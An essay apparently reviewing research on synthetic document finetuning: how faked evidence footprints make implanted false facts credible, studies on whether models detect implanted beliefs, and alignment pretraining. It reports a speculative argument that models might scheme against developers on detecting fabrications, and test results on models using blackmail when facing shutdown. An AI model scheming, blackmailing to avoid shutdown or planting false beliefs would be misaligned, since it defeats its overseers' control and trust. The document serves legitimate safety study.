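Suppose a full footprint of reports, passing mentions, disputes and later references appears for 90% of true facts and 2% of implanted ones. Finding one then favours truth by 45 to 1, which would make an undecided model 98% confident that the fact is true. Now suppose half of all designers learn to fake full footprints for 90% of their implanted facts, matching the rate for true facts, while the other designers stay at 2%. A full footprint then appears for 46% of implanted facts overall, so finding one favours truth by only about 2 to 1 and would make the same model 66% confident.

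The absence of a full footprint also becomes weaker evidence as faking spreads, but more slowly.

| Share of designers who fake footprints | A full footprint favours truth by | The lack of one counts against truth by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| 10% | 8.3 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

When half of designers fake footprints, a model that starts out undecided about a fact should give it a 66% chance of being true if it has a full footprint and a 16% chance if it doesn't. Faking a footprint therefore still helps a designer a lot, even if the model knows how common faking is. It stops helping only when nearly all designers do it.

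Faking footprints also makes it harder for a model to recognise true facts. If a discovery is real but surprising, its genuine footprint supports it by only the same 2 to 1.

These examples assume a model that starts out undecided. If it instead starts by giving each claim it has learned a 1 in 1,000 chance of being implanted, the odds in favour of each claim are 999 to 1. If half of designers fake a full footprint, the lack of one lowers those odds only to 185 to 1. Knowing about SDF should therefore weaken a belief only if the model has some other reason to doubt it, such as the claim's implausibility.

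### Traces that are hard to fake

A trace remains useful evidence if designers can't produce it at will. The best example is organic text outside the designer's control, though the amount depends on who the designer is. A researcher who finetunes a finished model can't change its pretraining data. The real Oxford reports in that data still won't mention the analysis of 14 million trades, however often synthetic documents cite it.

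A developer who trains a model from scratch has much more control and could rewrite the Oxford reports, add Aurelius Capital to real rankings of hedge funds, and shuffle the edited pages among the rest so that the story doesn't appear only late in training. But the developer would also have to edit texts about the fact's consequences, such as brokers' advice to customers and exam questions in behavioural finance, and keep every edited page consistent with the unedited ones.

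Even this developer doesn't control what the model reads after training. A user might upload a history of Fibonacci trading that never mentions Dr. Marconi, or the model might search the web for her. If a search finds independent mentions of 90% of true facts and 2% of implanted ones, it is 45 times as likely to find them for a true fact as for an implanted one, however many designers fake their training documents. To defeat the search, a designer would have to put false pages on the public web, where they would also mislead people.

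Measurements are hard to fake too. A model that can run code could check whether trades in real order data cluster at the 61.8% level. This would test only part of the claim, because some traders use Fibonacci levels deliberately.

An obscure fact, such as the village library's new roof, may have no such weakness, because no search is likely to settle it.

### Models that know about SDF

Slocum and colleagues tested whether knowing about SDF protects a model from it. They took the 2025 post by Wang and colleagues describing the method and removed its references to the facts they planned to implant. In one experiment, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before training it on the usual synthetic documents. In another, they put the post in the system prompt of models that already held implanted beliefs. Neither step reduced belief in the implanted facts.

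They also told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief in the false fact only slightly in models trained with SDF, but substantially in models that had received it in a prompt.

These results are evidence against the idea that current models apply the discount, but the experiment tested only whether awareness of the method weakens ordinary SDF. The post explains how to generate documents but not how to fake passing mentions or disputes, and the corpora did not try to reproduce the full footprint of a real fact. The experiment therefore did not test whether awareness cancels the benefit of imitating that footprint.

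Paraphrases may also be a poor way to teach a model about SDF, since they don't prepare it well for indirect tasks. A model trained on paraphrases of the post might be able to explain SDF without doubting its own beliefs. Putting the post in the prompt avoids this problem, but the post doesn't state that the model reading it has itself undergone SDF.

Models can sometimes identify what they were trained on, and four turns of questioning by a second model could help them identify the implanted fact. But when Slocum and colleagues asked models directly, the models named the fact about equally often whether the question described their recent training as true or false. Their answers seem to reflect the subject's prominence rather than any recognition that the claim was false.

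So far, more capable models have not been more likely to doubt implanted facts. The team implanted six facts in models from several families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family showed the same pattern after training on synthetic conversations. When a reasoning model wrote out its reasoning about an implanted fact, it changed its answer about whether the fact was true in at most about 10% of cases.

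Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned to use reasoning to question their beliefs. Future training might teach this, although they think the skill could be too specialised for developers to target. They acknowledge that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could use quirks of the training process to infer that some of its beliefs are false. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the experiment provides little evidence about that possibility.

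### Beliefs that stay on the surface

When Wang and colleagues published the method in 2025, one critic objected that the implanted beliefs would probably be superficial. A deeper part of the model might track which documents sounded synthetic, and the model might discover the falsehoods if it reflected on them. The critic compared the model to a party member in Soviet Russia who learns what *Pravda* prints and repeats it on suitable occasions without necessarily believing it.

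One of the method's developers replied that the training uses documents that look like web pages, not conversations in which a chatbot practices reciting claims. After this training, the chatbot asserts the claims too. Models that knew about the technique also couldn't say which of their beliefs came from it. Both sides agreed that experiments would have to decide the question.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers who use SDF to implant a belief still have to check whether the model holds it, just as they would with any other belief. The model may be playing a role, or may believe the claim only in some contexts.

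*Shallow Beliefs* is the best support for the objection, because its models passed the usual tests of belief but did not use the belief in later training. Even telling these models in a prompt that cheating was acceptable, as the documents had taught, worked unreliably. But that study was an attempt to overturn an existing association, and implanting an invented discovery doesn't require that.

Another participant in the 2025 debate proposed a stricter test. Researchers would implant 100 false facts, train the model to tell 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it could recognise the other 50. This training would push the model to use everything it has learned, including any internal record of which documents sounded synthetic. The participant expected the SDF models of the time to recognise the remaining false facts. The stricter probes that Slocum and colleagues used are similar, but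 they read the model's activations from outside, so they don't show whether the model itself could make the distinction.

### From detection to distrust

In *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (LessWrong, June 2026), Alexandre Variengien argues that a model that detected fabricated documents might also draw conclusions about the people who made them. The post discusses alignment pretraining, in which developers add synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training, hoping the model will behave like those systems.

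Variengien observes that such documents are "never referenced anywhere else in the corpus". He expects a capable model to recognise them as fabrications and to notice any gaps where developers have removed text. The model will then need a self-image that fits these discoveries. It could find one in stories about a child who rebels on learning that their parents have hidden the outside world. Its training data also contains real discussions of why developers don't trust AI systems, which fit the same story. A model that identified with the child might scheme against its developers.

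He calls the argument speculative, and the replies challenge several of its steps.

One commenter replies that there is no evidence for this yet, and thinks a model with no good example to follow is more likely to resent its later training than a well-prepared model is to resent its preparation. The commenter also cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that the apparent credibility of sources hardly affected belief. Variengien answers that this study used far less synthetic text than alignment pretraining does, and that egregious facts did look different inside the model. He agrees that the evidence for his view is weak.

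A second commenter argues that awareness may come too late to matter, because a model is unlikely to understand its situation during pretraining, and by the time it does, the documents will already have given it a good starting point. To resent the documents, the model would have to recall them in detail and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text it had seen. Variengien suggests instead that pretraining stores real and synthetic documents differently, and that the model's later personality uses this difference to reason about how it was made. Models do store some information about when they learned things, but nobody has shown that they use it this way.

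The same commenter doubts that a model would expect its data to look any particular way. Developers use synthetic text for many purposes, and cost, quality and availability affect every corpus. This also makes missing traces weaker evidence that a fact was implanted, except in extreme cases. For example, thousands of reports of a famous discovery would look odd in almost any corpus if no other text mentioned it. Variengien also distinguishes synthetic text that teaches skills from text that appears to describe the world, and expects models to object only to the second kind.

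Training on the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* made models misbehave more in a test that tempts them to use blackmail against a planned monitoring system, even before they learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that the models saw the implanted belief itself as bad. That would explain the misbehavior without any distrust of developers, so the result may not support him.

### The scale of alignment pretraining

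Variengien's comparison of scale overstates the size of alignment pretraining. His figure of 11 billion tokens is the total that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, generated for two opposite experiments. About half of their 14.9 million documents show AI systems behaving well and the rest show them behaving badly. Each model trained on only one kind, with 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, the last stage before a model learns to act as an assistant. Those 5.5 billion tokens are about 1% of its training data, but still 275 times the 20 million that Slocum and colleagues used per fact.

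The models had 6.9 billion parameters. In multiple-choice scenarios, a model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved systems reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%. On questions that the synthetic documents had not covered, the documents about well-behaved systems reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. The models then received identical training as assistants and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this, the rate on the original questions was 9% with the documents about well-behaved systems and 34% without them.

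These models showed no sign of a backlash. But Variengien predicts one only in models that understand their situation well, and the models tested were small. The questions were also about what an AI would do, which does not directly test whether the model trusts its developers.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested part of the same dataset on a stronger reasoning model. The researchers used 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens), then trained the model on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks without safety training. The documents still had the expected effect on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but it was smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. Average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly.

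This is some evidence against a backlash in a more capable model, but also against a large benefit. OpenAI used only about 6% as much synthetic text per model as Tice and colleagues did, and did not check whether the documents made the model better at recognising tests.

### Alternatives to imitation

A developer can influence a model in other ways that don't risk the model's trust, though some of them can't implant a false fact.

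| Approach | Can it implant an invented fact? | What a suspicious model might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate an organic footprint | Yes | No support in text the designer doesn't control |
| Label the synthetic documents | Yes, in current models | That the documents are synthetic, which the label admits |
| Give real documents more weight | No | An unusual selection of documents |
| Teach values without false claims | No | Discussions that never took place |

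Several people in the LessWrong discussion recommend labelling the documents so that the model knows what they are for, and Variengien supports this. Labels should do little to weaken the implanted belief in current models, since even repeated warnings that a document was false barely weakened belief. But the same result shows a conflict between implanting a fact and being honest about it. The label protects trust only if the model eventually takes notice of it, and a model that acted on the label would not believe the implanted fact. Stories about admirable AI systems don't have this conflict, because a story can set an example without anyone believing that it happened.

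Models can learn to act on a label if enough training gives it a meaning. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about their coined token, which marks a mode where an AI may misbehave. They then trained it to give dangerous advice in that mode. On tests of wider misbehaviour without the token, it misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts but none of the documents. But prompts resembling those from the harmful training brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token, and the method did not work reliably in smaller and larger models from the same family. A label such as "this is only an exercise" might be similarly unreliable.

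Developers could instead repeat real texts that portray AI systems, or cooperation in general, favorably. These texts already have genuine authors, critics and later references, so developers would not need to fake them. The commenter who raised this idea suspects that too few suitable texts exist, and Variengien agrees.

Choosing which real documents to include can still distort a model's picture of the world. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from pretraining data, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the data. This reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, a much smaller reduction than adding good examples produced. Filtering also creates a gap that a suspicious model might notice. A model trained on text about language models, but on almost nothing about their dangers, could infer that someone had removed the rest.

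*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its models on documents about a real text, the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. The prompts forbid the model that writes these documents from adding facts about the world that aren't in the constitution. The documents may not cite people with credentials, since such people either don't exist or never said what the document attributes to them. They include dates and authors' names only when needed.

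Under the same prompts, many documents can be off topic and some should be neutral about the constitution or criticise it, which gives them some of the traces that a footprint would have. Because the constitution exists, real writing about it can also support the synthetic documents. Documents about Dr. Marconi's effect will never have that support, because the effect is invented.

The method still involves some pretence. A synthetic podcast transcript records a conversation that nobody had, and the prompts allow documents written as if they were posts from Anthropic. A suspicious model could object to this, but it would not find the main claim false.

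Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model used blackmail in a fictional scenario where it faced shutdown. Training on over 300 million tokens of these documents, including some stories, reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. A corpus that emphasised positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories were enough to reduce misbehaviour. The improvement also lasted through further harmlessness training. Most of the effects in OpenAI's study, which used different documents and no safety training, did not last through further training.

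Models trained this way still described Claude's beliefs differently from their own, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully adopted the character. The concern is similar to the 2025 objection about surface beliefs, since a model can know what a character is supposed to think without thinking it.

Teaching values can still involve doubtful claims. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. The documents said that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for other beings, and that organisations get better results when they consider animal welfare. The documents drew on a list of 50 institutions. The researchers found appeals to trusted institutions especially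 effective, although Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when teaching facts.

The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The comparison favours the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. If the effect fades that quickly, a developer has little reason to risk a model's trust by inventing institutional support.

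Training can also make a claim about a model's own character true, which it can't do for a claim about traders. If documents say that Claude admits its mistakes, and training on them makes Claude do so, every later conversation in which Claude admits a mistake is a genuine trace that the developer doesn't have to write.
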